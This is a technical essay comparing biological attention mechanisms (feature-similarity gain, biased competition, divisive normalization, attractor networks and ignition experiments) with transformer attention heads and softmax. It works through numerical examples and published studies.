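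The attentional template and the query differ in how long they last. Eimer (2014), in *The neural basis of attentional control in visual search*, defines the template as a representation that becomes active before the search starts, which fits the extra firing of IT neurons while monkeys waited for the array. An attention head computes a query, compares it with the keys and does not use it again. The template also exists before the stimuli appear, whereas when a language model generates text, the keys of earlier tokens exist before the query that is compared with them.

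What counts as a match also differs. A template for something red favours red things, but an attention head uses separate matrices to produce queries and keys, so a token's query need not resemble its own key or the keys of similar tokens. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0) for a noun and (0, 1) for a pronoun. If the query matrix swaps the two entries and the key matrix leaves them alone, a pronoun's query is (1, 0), which matches the key of every noun and of no pronoun. Training determines what counts as a match, which can be any relationship that helps the model predict text.

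The best template can also differ from the target. Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, note that when the distractors are very similar to the target, enhancing neighbouring neurons is more efficient than enhancing the neurons that prefer the target. For example, if a target moves at 0 degrees and a distractor at 10 degrees, and neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 40 degrees, a neuron that prefers 0 degrees gives 1.00 for the target and 0.97 for the distractor, because its tuning curve is almost flat near the peak. A neuron that prefers −40 degrees gives 0.61 and 0.46, a difference about five times as large.

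### Matching the neuron or the stimulus

In 1999, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo proposed the feature-similarity gain principle, in which attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how similar the attended feature is to the neuron's preferred feature. In a rival hypothesis, feature matching, the factor depends on how similar the attended feature is to the stimulus the neuron is responding to. The distinction matters for transformers because a head computes each key from the candidate token's current content and has no fixed preference to compare with the query.

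*Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex* (Martinez-Trujillo and Treue, 2004) tested the two hypotheses on 135 MT neurons in two macaques. The monkey ignored a pattern of moving dots inside the neuron's receptive field and attended to a second pattern on the other side of the screen. Each pattern moved either in the neuron's preferred direction or in the opposite direction. The table shows the average ratios between responses.

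| Direction inside the receptive field | Attending to the same direction ÷ attending to the opposite one | Attending to the neuron's preferred direction ÷ attending to the opposite one |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Opposite | 0.87 | 1.13 |

Feature matching predicts ratios above 1 throughout the middle column, but the lower ratio in that column is 0.87. The ratios in the right-hand column are almost equal, as feature similarity predicts. Attention to the preferred direction raised the response by about an eighth, whichever way the dots in the receptive field were moving.

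One objection is that a matching stimulus might only cause stronger inhibition, since some MT neurons fire below their baseline rate when dots move in the opposite direction. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue repeated the analysis with 13 neurons that fired above baseline for both directions and found the same pattern of ratios. The sample was too small for the reduction with the opposite direction to reach statistical significance, but the difference between the two feature-matching ratios was highly significant.

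Another part of the experiment measured how the gain changes with the angle between the attended direction and the preferred one. The lecture slides in NYU's *Feature-based attention* (2021) give the straight line that best fits the population:

gain = 1.06 − 0.00083 × (angle in degrees)

The gain is therefore 1.06 when the monkey attends to the preferred direction and 0.91 when it attends to the opposite one. The gain can vary much more in individual neurons, and the line for one example neuron runs from 1.45 down to about 0.48.

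A query–key match looks more like the feature-matching hypothesis, which these results rule out for MT. But the two hypotheses have similar consequences for a whole population. Suppose one group of neurons fires at 10 spikes per second to upward motion and 2 to downward motion, and a second group does the reverse. With the gains above, attending to upward motion raises the summed response to an upward stimulus from 12 to 12.4 and lowers the response to a downward stimulus from 12 to 11.2. The population then responds more strongly to the matching stimulus, although no neuron's gain depends on the stimulus. A query can therefore favour the same stimuli as feature-based attention even though the mechanism in single neurons is different.

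Feature matching may also be right in some visual areas. In earlier recordings from V4, Motter found that responses to a stimulus increased when its colour or orientation matched the attended one. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue acknowledged that these results do not follow the feature-similarity principle.

Studies also disagree about the shape of the gain curve. A straight line implies that the gain keeps falling as the difference in direction grows. In *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity*, Yoo, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) found instead that attention strongly suppresses features close to the attended one, with the lowest responses for directions 60 to 90 degrees away. For shapes, in *Evidence for a shape-similarity gain model for object-based attention*, Valentine, Zhang and colleagues (2025) favour a gain that declines steadily as similarity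 to the attended shape decreases.

A dot product can produce either curve. If a query and a key represent directions as points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which falls steadily from 1 at 0 degrees to −1 at 180 degrees. If the vectors also contain cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the dot product for an angle Δ is cos Δ + cos 2Δ. This is 2 at 0 degrees, 0 at 60 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, but it returns to 0 at 180 degrees. The shape of the neural gain curve therefore cannot confirm or rule out a query-like comparison.

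### Who supplies the bias?

In Reynolds and Heeger's model, someone has to choose the attention field in advance. The equations describe how the field affects neurons, but not how the brain creates it. DeYoe, Huddleston and Greenberg (2024), in *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal*, liken the attention field to Desimone and Duncan's template. In their account, the demands of a task lead to a "priority weighting" of the available information, which then determines the pattern of gain across a cortical area. The signals typically come from frontal and parietal cortex, but DeYoe and colleagues set aside how the brain arrives at the weighting.

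Each head in a transformer computes its queries from the tokens' own vectors, so a transformer does not need an outside source of this kind. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a layer with eight heads computes 8,000 queries at once, each with its own set of weights over the candidates. The layer as a whole therefore does not attend to any single thing. An attention field corresponds to just one query's set of weights, because it has one gain for each neuron at a given time and serves a single goal even when it has several peaks.

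Part of this contrast depends on what modellers choose to include. A monkey's cue is also a stimulus that enters through its eyes, and other parts of its brain turn the cue into a bias. Reynolds and Heeger's model omits those parts. In a language model, a user's instruction is a series of tokens, like the rest of the input. Earlier layers can mix information from the instruction into a later token's vector, which changes the queries that the token produces. It would be fairer to compare a transformer with a model that includes both the visual cortex and the areas that control it.

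The brain's bias may also be less precise in space than that of an attention head, which can give two adjacent tokens completely different logits. DeYoe and a colleague used fMRI to measure how each small volume of visual cortex responds as a person's focus of attention moves around a ring of patterns. According to DeYoe and colleagues, attention affects such a volume over a region with about 1.5 to 3 times the radius of the region in which a stimulus drives it.

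### Strength and relevance

A stimulus's strength and relevance can differ, as they do for a bright distractor or a faint target. Reynolds and Heeger's model represents strength with the drive and relevance with the attentional gain. It multiplies the two, so doubling the contrast doubles the product at any gain.

A logit combines everything about a candidate in one dot product, which equals the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer key helps a token only when its logit is positive. Doubling the key's length turns a logit of 2 into 4, which multiplies the exponential by 7.4, but it turns a logit of −2 into −4, which divides the exponential by 7.4. Key length therefore differs from stimulus contrast, which strengthens relevant and irrelevant stimuli alike when it increases.

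To behave like contrast, strength has to be a separate term that adds to the logit, because exponentiation turns addition into multiplication. An ordinary dot product can contain such a term. If q̄ is the average of all the queries in a head, then

q_i · k_j = q̄ · k_j + (q_i − q̄) · k_j

The first term on the right is the same for every query, so it gives token j a general advantage or disadvantage. Only the second term depends on token i's query.

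Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, made this general advantage explicit. They worked with vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and treat each square as a token. From each token's vector, a head computes one extra number, b_j, and adds it to the token's logit for every query. If s_ij is the ordinary logit, the weight becomes

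weight of j for query i = exp(s_ij) exp(b_j) / Σ_m exp(s_im) exp(b_m)

The factor exp(b_j) multiplies the token's strength before the division, so it also appears in the sum that divides every candidate's strength. It therefore acts as a gain at the same point as Reynolds and Heeger's attention field. In the earlier pronoun example, "chicken", "road" and "because" had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding a bias of 0.69 to "road" doubles its strength and changes the weights to 0.534, 0.393 and 0.072.

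The token bias occupies the same place in the equation as the attention field, but it depends only on the candidate, not the query, which makes it more like the strength of a stimulus. It also resembles a bias that Desimone and Duncan attributed to long-term memory. People notice their own name in a nearby conversation, and targets they have long practiced searching for are hard to ignore when the task changes. In a head with a token bias, the match term represents current relevance. The equation doesn't determine which factor should be called "attention", because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

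### Testing the token bias

Herr and colleagues added the bias to trained image classifiers, then trained the three smaller models for another 70 passes through the data and the largest for another 30. The correlation between the learned bias and a token's average logit across all queries was about 0.5 in the early layers and about 0.98 in the last layers, although the models were not trained to produce it.

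They then used the bias to discard tokens as candidates before computing their keys and values. Each head kept 90 per cent of the tokens in the first layer, and the share fell steadily to 10 per cent in the last. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Original | With bias | With bias, most candidates discarded in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.13 | 72.66 | 69.10 |
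| DeiT-S | 79.83 | 80.19 | 78.55 |
| DeiT-B | 81.80 | 81.79 | 80.59 |
| ViT-L | 85.95 | 85.85 | 84.66 |

The bias by itself made little difference. The small gains in the first two models could come from the extra training, since the comparison is with the original models. In the right-hand column, the heads selected which candidates to keep without using any query, and three of the four models lost only 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Herr and colleagues also compared this shared selection with one made separately for each query, and the gap between the two almost disappeared in the final layers.

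This limits the analogy between queries and templates. In the late layers of these models, the queries largely select the same tokens, so most of the selection does not depend on the individual query. The loss in performance was also small for a DeiT-S model that had to find and outline separate objects, with its score for locating them falling from 43.3 to 42.7. This suggests that the overlap does not arise only because a classifier needs a single label for the whole image. Language models could still behave differently, because processing different words in a text often requires different information.

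These experiments do not test a bias that changes with the task. To test that, an experimenter would have to show a network the same image twice and change only what it has to look for, as in the recordings from monkeys. Feature-similarity gain is easy to test this way in convolutional networks, an older type of image model whose units respond to features in small patches. The experimenter can multiply each unit's activity according to its preference for the target and change nothing else, so any improvement must come from the gain. In an animal, attention may also change the noise in the neurons and the correlations between them. A comparable test for a transformer would change the instruction and measure separately how much the token bias and the match term changed.

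### Responses and weighted values

In Reynolds and Heeger's model, the result of the division is the neuron's firing rate. The neuron's preferences determine what that rate represents, so when a stimulus wins the competition, the neurons that represent it fire more.

A softmax weight only scales a value, and the head passes on only the weighted sum of the values, so later layers do not receive the weights. A large weight can have little effect if the value is small. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Different matrices produce the key and the value, so a token can receive its weight because of one property and supply information about another. For example, the key for "chicken" could mark it as a noun while its value describes a bird.

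The neural model is more similar to an attention head if it includes the next stage of processing. If another neuron receives the normalized responses R_i through synapses with strengths v_i, its input is Σ_i v_i R_i, which has the same form as an attention head's weighted sum. But the synaptic strengths hardly change during a glance, so a given neuron's activity always makes the same kind of contribution. A transformer computes the values afresh for each text, so the value for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

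### The 1999 model as a weighted sum

The 1999 model of biased competition is closer to an attention head, although its usual form hides the resemblance. In that form the response is y = BE / (E + I + A), where E and I are the total excitation and inhibition, and A is the decay constant rather than the attention field. Let s_i be the sum of the excitatory and inhibitory weights for stimulus i:

s_i = w_i⁺ + w_i⁻

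The denominator is then Σ_j s_j x_j + A, where x_j is the input activity that stimulus j produces. The numerator, BE, is the sum of the terms B w_i⁺ x_i. Multiplying and dividing each term by s_i gives

y = Σ_i a_i r_i

a_i = s_i x_i / (Σ_j s_j x_j + A)

r_i = B w_i⁺ / s_i

Here a_i is the influence of stimulus i, and r_i is the response the neuron would approach if that stimulus appeared alone and were very strong. They correspond to the weight and the value in an attention head.

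The earlier example, with B = 1 and A = 0.1, provides a check. The preferred stimulus has weights of 1 and 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. The poor stimulus has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so s = 1 and r = 0.2. Attending to the poor stimulus multiplies both of its weights by 5, which raises its s to 5 and leaves its r at 0.2. The influences are 1/6.1 = 0.164 and 5/6.1 = 0.820, and the response is

0.164 × 1 + 0.820 × 0.2 = 0.33

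as before. The influences add up to 0.984. The decay constant accounts for the missing 0.016, like a phantom key with a value of zero.

Attention and the activity of the input change only the influence of a stimulus, while the ratio of excitation to inhibition sets its value. This explains how a stimulus can produce a weak response by itself and still dominate the response to a pair. Reynolds and colleagues found that the probe's weight in the average was between 0 and 1 in 16 of the 18 V4 neurons in their first experiment. For one neuron it was 0.11, so the reference stimulus almost completely determined the response. For another it was 0.82, and the probe dominated. They attributed such differences to the total strength of the connections from each stimulus's inputs, which is s in the new form.

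The weighted sum also gives an estimate of attention's gain in the recordings. If A is small, the ratio of the probe's influence to the reference's influence equals the ratio of their s x terms. Attention to the probe multiplies this ratio by the gain, and attention to the reference divides it by the gain. In V4, across all pairs, attention to the probe raised its influence from 0.55 to 0.74. The ratio rose from 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 to 0.74/0.26 = 2.85, which implies a gain of 2.3. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

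| Stimulus pairs | Gain when attending to the probe | Gain when attending to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| V2, all | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| V4, all | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| V2, significant effects only | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| V4, significant effects only | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The gain for a typical pair is thus about 2, well below the factor of 5 in the 1999 simulations. A gain of 2.3 is equivalent to adding 0.85 to a logit, slightly less than the lead of 1 that "chicken" had over "road". These figures are rough because they come from regression lines across many neurons and ignore the decay constant and a small general increase in firing.

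The 1999 model also multiplies each stimulus's input to the neuron by a separate gain, much as an attention head gives each candidate its own weight. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, each neuron has one gain, which multiplies its whole drive, whichever stimulus produced it. Suppose that a good and a poor stimulus contribute 1 and 0.2 to a neuron's drive and 1 each to its pool, and that σ is 0.1. If attention applies a gain of 50 to neurons tuned to the poor stimulus but not to this neuron, its response in Reynolds and Heeger's model falls to 1.2 / (1 + 50 + 0.1) = 0.02. In the 1999 model, a gain of 50 on the poor stimulus's input brings the response to 0.22, close to the attended stimulus's value of 0.2. The neuron in the 1999 model therefore passes on the attended content, while in Reynolds and Heeger's model other neurons have to carry it.

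The 1999 model still differs from an attention head in several ways. Its influences grow in proportion to the inputs rather than exponentially, and its values lie between zero and the neuron's maximum rate, whereas a transformer's values can be negative. It also has no equivalent of the query. The experimenter decides which stimulus receives the factor of 5, and Reynolds and colleagues wrote that the exact mechanism behind the increase was unknown.

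A weight also applies to more content in a transformer than in the visual cortex. In the original transformer, an attention head applies the same weight to all 64 entries of a value. In the visual cortex, each neuron has its own connections, so the same pair of stimuli can produce an even mixture in one neuron and a response dominated by one stimulus in its neighbour. A population of such neurons is more like many attention heads, each with single-entry values.

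## Competition that settles over time

The 1999 model's formula for a neuron's response gives the value that the response settles to over time. The differential equation behind it can be written as dy/dt = BE − (E + I + A)y, so the response approaches its final value at the rate E + I + A. In the earlier example with two stimuli, this rate is 2.1 without attention and 6.1 with attention to the preferred stimulus. Attention therefore makes the response settle about three times as fast, in addition to making it larger.

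A neural circuit takes time to reach a normalized response. How it gets there determines whether the competition ends in a compromise or a single winner, and whether the result lasts after the stimulus is gone.

### Grossberg's shunting network

Neurons have a limited range, so weak inputs can disappear in noise and strong ones can drive every neuron close to its maximum. Suppose that two neurons receive inputs of 90 and 10, and that each responds independently according to I / (1 + I). Their responses are 0.99 and 0.91, which hides most of the difference between the inputs. Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, describes a solution in which each input excites its own neuron and inhibits all the others:

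dx_i/dt = −A x_i + (B − x_i) I_i − x_i Σ_{k≠i} I_k

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i, A is the rate of passive decay and B is the maximum activity. Engineers and physiologists call this a shunting equation because the activity multiplies the inputs instead of simply adding to them. Setting dx_i/dt to zero gives

x_i = B I_i / (A + Σ_k I_k)

This is divisive normalization with an exponent of 1, and A is its constant. If A and B are both 1, the two responses become 0.89 and 0.10. The network has a single steady state for any set of inputs, and its activity decays to zero when the inputs end.

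To keep a pattern in short-term memory, a network needs feedback. Grossberg (1973), in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks*, analysed a network in which each neuron also excites itself and inhibits the others with a signal f(x) that depends on its own activity. Suppose that the inputs have ended, and let X_i be neuron i's share of the total activity. The shares then change according to

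dX_i/dt = B X_i [h(x_i) − Σ_k X_k h(x_k)]

where h(x) = f(x)/x is the feedback signal per unit of activity. A neuron's share grows if its h is above the weighted average for the network.

If f is linear, h is the same for every neuron and the shares never change. The network can store any pattern, but it also amplifies noise. With f(x) = x and B greater than A, the total activity settles at B − A from any starting level above zero, even if the initial activity was only noise. If f grows more slowly than a straight line, weaker neurons have higher h, and the shares become equal. If f grows faster than a straight line, the strongest neuron has the highest h and ends up with all the activity. For example, if f(x) = x² and the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first neuron's share grows and the other two shrink.

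Repeatedly applying a power to three numbers and rescaling them to sum to one gives a simple picture of the three cases.

| Round | Unchanged | Square | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |

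Three rounds of squaring give the same result as a single power law with an exponent of 8. The exponent acts as an inverse temperature, so one sufficiently sharp softmax could do the same, and repetition by itself therefore explains little.

Grossberg's network also has a threshold for the total activity, which the table leaves out. Suppose that one neuron has already won, that f(x) = x², and that B = 1 and A = 0.09. Its activity changes according to

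dx/dt = −0.09x + (1 − x)x²

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, 0.1 or 0.9. The middle value is unstable, so activity that starts at 0.09 falls to 0, while activity that starts at 0.11 climbs to 0.9 and stays there without any input.

A network of this kind suppresses noise, but it can hold only one item. To address this, Grossberg used a sigmoid signal, which grows faster than a straight line at low activity, is roughly linear in the middle and levels off at the top. This signal produces what he called a quenching threshold. Neurons that start below the threshold fall silent, and the network exaggerates the differences among the others and stores the result. A burst of arousal after an unexpected event could weaken the inhibition and lower the threshold, so that the network stores features it would otherwise have lost. The 1973 theorems assume that every neuron inhibits all the others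 equally, so the networks they describe are closer to softmax than to the tuned pools of the visual cortex.

### A circuit with one steady state

Heeger's 1992 equation does not specify a circuit. In *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024) analysed a circuit that settles to exactly the responses the equation gives. Two older circuit models, the Wilson–Cowan model and the stabilized supralinear network, only approximate those responses, and only for some parameter values.

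The circuit pairs each excitatory neuron, with membrane potential y, with an inhibitory neuron, with membrane potential a. In a simple version with positive inputs, the equations are

τ_y dy_i/dt = −√a_i y_i + b_i z_i

τ_a da_i/dt = −a_i + σ² + Σ_j W_ij y_j² a_j

Here z_i is the drive, b_i is a gain on the input, W contains the weights of the normalization pool, and the two constants τ determine how quickly the neurons change. The firing rate of the excitatory neuron is y_i². Each excitatory neuron sends feedback to itself, and the inhibitory neuron reduces this feedback, so y returns to zero faster when a is large. When the first equation reaches its steady state, √a_i y_i equals b_i z_i. The inhibitory neuron's recurrent input is then a weighted sum of the squared drives, and the firing rate is

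y_i² = (b_i z_i)² / (σ² + Σ_j W_ij (b_j z_j)²)

The gain b multiplies the drive in both the numerator and the denominator, as the attention field does in Reynolds and Heeger's model.

With one neuron of each type, a drive of 2, and σ, W and b all equal to 1, the firing rate settles at 4/5 = 0.8. But if the neurons start from rest and have equal time constants, the rate first rises to about 1.6 because inhibition takes time to build up. The steady-state equation does not describe this initial burst.

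Rawat and colleagues proved that this version of the circuit has only one steady state for a given input and returns to it after a small disturbance, whatever the parameters. For arbitrary feedback between the excitatory neurons, they proved stability only for the smallest circuit and relied on simulations for larger ones. Stability is useful for gain control, but a circuit with a single steady state cannot store a winner, because the excitatory neurons fall silent when the drive falls to zero. The circuit can use an attentional gain, but something else has to maintain it.

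### Attractor models of biased competition

An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a network returns after a small disturbance. A network with several attractors can reach different final states from different starting points, even with the same input. *Attention in natural scenes* (Rolls and Deco, 2006) describes a 2002 attractor model of inferior temporal cortex (IT) by Trappenberg, Rolls and Stringer. The model belongs to a broader theory of biased competition that Deco and Rolls presented in 2005.

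In the IT model, each learned object has its own attractor. Input from an earlier visual area acts as a cue, and the excitatory connections between IT neurons complete the corresponding pattern. Objects near the centre of gaze supply stronger cues because more of the cortex represents that part of the visual field. A top-down signal adds input to the neurons that represent the expected object.

The model addresses recordings from monkeys that searched a screen for two objects. They got juice for touching one and salt water for touching the other. The table shows the average width of IT receptive fields, measured with an object that made the neuron fire strongly.

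| Objects on the screen | Blank background | Natural scene |
|---|---|---|
| The effective object alone | 77.6° | 22.0° |
| Two objects, the other one the target | 17.2° | 15.6° |
| Two objects, the effective one the target | 47.0° | 19.2° |

Making the effective object the target nearly tripled the width of the receptive field on a blank background, but increased it by only about a quarter in a natural scene. In the model, this difference comes from the strength of the competing cues. On a blank background, even a weak cue far from the centre of gaze can lead the network to the object's attractor. In a crowded scene, whatever lies near the centre of gaze usually determines the final state, even when the top-down bias is seven times as strong as in the blank-background simulation. Much of the evidence for biased competition comes from displays with only two objects, so it may overstate the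 effect of attention in ordinary vision.

However, the receptive-field data do not show that IT has several stable states, because Deco and Rolls obtained similar results in 2004 with a feedforward hierarchical network that has competition within each layer. Activity that outlasts a stimulus, such as the firing in IT during the delay before a search, is more direct evidence, but it could depend on another area. Rolls and Deco suggest that short-term memory in the prefrontal cortex supplies the bias. If so, a network with several stable states could hold the template while a network with only one resolves the competition.

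### Ignition in monkeys and mice

Ignition requires more than a normalized response. According to global neuronal workspace theory, activity must exceed a threshold to sustain itself after the stimulus ends; otherwise, it quickly fades. The winning neuron in the earlier example has these properties on a small scale, with its threshold at 0.1 and its stable state at 0.9.

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, looked for ignition in monkeys. On half the trials, a faint circle 2 degrees wide appeared for 50 milliseconds while the monkey looked at a fixation point. After another 450 milliseconds, the monkey moved its eyes to where the circle had been, or to a grey dot if it had not detected one. The monkeys reported a circle on about 5 to 10 per cent of the trials without one. They detected 80 per cent of the circles at a contrast between 2.5 and 7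 per cent, depending on the circle's distance from the centre of gaze.

The researchers recorded from V1, V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and compared detected and missed circles of the same contrast. For the faintest circles, activity on misses was 46 per cent of the level on hits in V1 but only 14 per cent in V4, so most of the loss occurred before the signal reached the frontal cortex. For circles of intermediate contrast, the figures were 62 per cent in V4 and 33 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. For the clearest circles, they were 83 and 22 per cent, so a miss could follow a strong response in the visual cortex.

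V1 and V4 responded at least as strongly to clear circles that the monkeys missed as to faint ones they detected, so the strength of the visual response did not determine the report. Prefrontal activity distinguished hits from misses more categorically, and on hits it lasted until the eye movement. The researchers also stimulated V1 with five electrical pulses, which can produce an illusory spot of light. V4 activity on misses was 16 per cent of its level on hits for weak currents, 42 per cent for intermediate ones and 83 per cent for strong ones. The pulses enter the cortex at V1, whereas a visual stimulus can also reach higher areas by other routes, so this result supports the explanation that signals from V1 can be lost at different stages.

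The researchers reproduced these patterns in a model with only five variables, each representing one brain region. Strong connections between its parietal and frontal regions allow activity above a threshold to sustain itself. Random fluctuations occasionally push activity over the threshold without a stimulus, which produces false alarms. In the monkeys, higher activity before the expected stimulus also made false alarms more likely, as one would expect if the neurons started closer to a threshold.

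These results fit ignition well, but they are weaker evidence that ignition is persistent and sudden. The monkeys had to remember the circle's location for almost half a second, and the recorded prefrontal neurons help to plan eye movements, so the neurons' sustained firing could represent the planned movement. Van Vugt and colleagues accepted that their design did not separate conscious experience from reporting, although they cited an earlier experiment in which prefrontal neurons followed what monkeys consciously perceived even when the monkeys did not report it. The activity curves are also averages over many trials. In the model, sudden ignitions at different times produce a gradual rise in the average, so a smooth average does not show whether activity rises suddenly or gradually on individual trials.

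The location of the threshold is also uncertain. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) combined a small network model with data from two experiments on mice. The prefrontal cortex was necessary for a late wave of activity in V1 that accompanied the animals' reports, but it acted only through the parietal cortex, which could still block the wave. In *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a model from the anatomy and physiology of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus. It reproduced neural and behavioural results from mice detecting weak touches. A detection threshold is therefore not enough to show that a loop through the prefrontal cortex is involved.

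*Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (2026) simulated ignition followed by sustained activity in a network of spiking neurons that had learned to associate events separated in time. The model shows that such a network can perform the task, but it offers little independent support for workspace theory because it is based on that theory's assumptions.

### The missing response at stimulus offset

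The Cogitate consortium ran a more demanding test of the theory's claims about timing in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories agreed on the predictions and the criteria for failure before seeing the results. The other theory, integrated information theory, locates consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex.

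The experiment had 256 participants, of whom 120 underwent fMRI and 102 had recordings of the magnetic fields around the head. The remaining 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside the skull. All the participants viewed clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for specific targets.

Workspace theorists predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared, and another after it disappeared. In between, the brain would hold the information in a silent form. The second ignition would update the workspace because the participant now saw a blank screen.

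Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in this analysis, 123 detected a response when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted responses to both its appearance and its disappearance. The same method did find this pattern at 10 electrodes in the visual cortex. A more flexible analysis found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came only 0.15 seconds after the image changed.

The prefrontal cortex also carried limited information about the images. A decoding program could use prefrontal activity to distinguish faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. With activity from the back of the cortex, it was more than 95 per cent accurate for roughly as long as the image was visible. Neither the electrodes nor fMRI detected prefrontal information about which way a face was turned, although participants could see this clearly. The planned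 measure of communication between areas did not support workspace theory either, though an exploratory measure showed brief links with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time. The results also contradicted integrated information theory, because they did not show the sustained synchrony it predicted within the back of the cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues considered the missing offset response the most serious problem for workspace theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the plan for related experiments on monkeys and mice, no longer includes a strong prediction about offset. It notes that an animal might not notice the end of a stimulus that is irrelevant to its task. This may also explain the human result, since the durations were irrelevant to that task too. But the human participants were looking directly at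 large, clear images. Dropping the prediction after it failed also makes the theory harder to refute.

The human experiment could not test whether ignition has a threshold or an all-or-none response near the limit of visibility, because all the images were easy to see. The results mainly challenge the account of how conscious content lasts and changes. The two experiments also relied on different ideas of persistence. In the monkey model, activity sustains itself after the stimulus, while the prediction for people was a short burst followed by silent storage.

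### One softmax step

With two candidates, softmax reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their logits. If β now stands for the inverse temperature, the first candidate's weight is

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s₁ − s₂)))

The slope of this curve is βw₁(1 − w₁). It reaches its maximum of β/4 when the logits are equal and the weight is 0.5. With β = 1, increasing the lead by 0.1 raises the weight by at most 0.025.

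A large β makes the curve look like a switch. With β = 100, leads of −0.05 and 0.05 give weights of 0.007 and 0.993. A steep response is therefore poor evidence of ignition on its own. The weights also depend only on the difference between the candidates. Two faint candidates therefore still share all the weight, whereas two faint stimuli might both fail to ignite a workspace.

The two mechanisms differ more clearly in persistence. If the two scores in a softmax become equal again, each weight returns to 0.5, whatever it was before. In Grossberg's network, the winning neuron stays at 0.9 after its input has ended. A network with several stable states can therefore respond differently to the same input depending on its past, while a single softmax calculation depends only on its current input.

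### Softmax in a loop

Softmax can acquire a threshold and a memory if its output becomes its next input. A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors, so that it can recover a complete pattern from a damaged one. Ramsauer and colleagues connected a modern version of this network with transformers in 2020. If the stored patterns are x_i and the current state is q, one update is

new q = Σ_i softmax(β x_i · q) x_i

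This is an attention head whose keys and values are the same stored patterns and whose output becomes the next query.

Suppose the network stores only two patterns, the numbers 1 and −1. The update then simplifies to new q = tanh(βq), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With β = 2, a state of 0.3 becomes 0.54, then 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. A state of −0.3 settles at about −0.96. The network therefore has two stable states, with a threshold at zero between them. With β = 0.5, both starting states settle at zero.

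The difference depends on whether a small lead grows in each round. Near zero, a small change in q changes the difference between the logits by twice as much. The first weight changes by β/4 times that amount, and the output changes by twice as much as the weight. The slope of one round is therefore 2 × β/4 × 2 = β. Small differences grow if β is above 1, which gives the loop two stable states, and shrink if β is below 1, which gives it one.

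*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) adds context to this type of memory. Each stored pattern has a gate. The context activates some gates, gates for similar patterns inhibit one another, and the gates and the retrieved patterns reinforce each other with strength λ. When the system settles, each pattern's logit is the sum of its match with the query, a context bias proportional to λ, and feedback from the retrieval weights proportional to λ².

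They proved that the system has only one steady state if

βλ² / 2η < 1

where η measures how stable the gates are by themselves. If β = 1 and η = 0.5, this condition holds for λ below 1. Context then shifts the result smoothly. Stronger feedback could produce a winner-take-all outcome, although failing to meet the condition does not prove that there are several stable states.

In a separate analysis of the gates alone, stronger inhibition eventually gave one pattern almost all the probability. However, the gate equations are linear, and above the critical strength of inhibition the gates' activity grows without limit. This growth doesn't show in the softmax output, because softmax converts any activity, however large, into probabilities that sum to one. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the gates are a weaker analogy for a brain circuit than Grossberg's network, where B limits the activity.

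Choraria and colleagues also compared the theory with the language model Llama-3-8B. They reported that context first narrows the set of relevant memories and the query then distinguishes between those that remain. Their comparison used a first-order approximation, which omits the feedback between retrieval and gates because that feedback is a second-order effect. The comparison therefore supports the idea that context biases retrieval, but it does not show that Llama-3 settles through a feedback loop.

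### Layers and generated text

While processing a token, an ordinary transformer passes a head's output to the next layer, which has different matrices, rather than back to the same head. Successive layers can still approximate repeated retrieval, so depth could produce a nearly all-or-none response without recurrence. In the example with β = 2, twelve identical layers would turn a starting state of 0.001 into 0.95 and a state of −0.001 into −0.95.

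A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a close competition needs more rounds. A starting difference of 0.3 exceeds 0.9 after three rounds, whereas one of 0.0001 reaches only 0.38 after twelve. A recurrent circuit could run for more rounds. In a trained transformer, later layers may also perform different operations instead of repeating the same competition, so the number of layers alone does not show that anything is settling.

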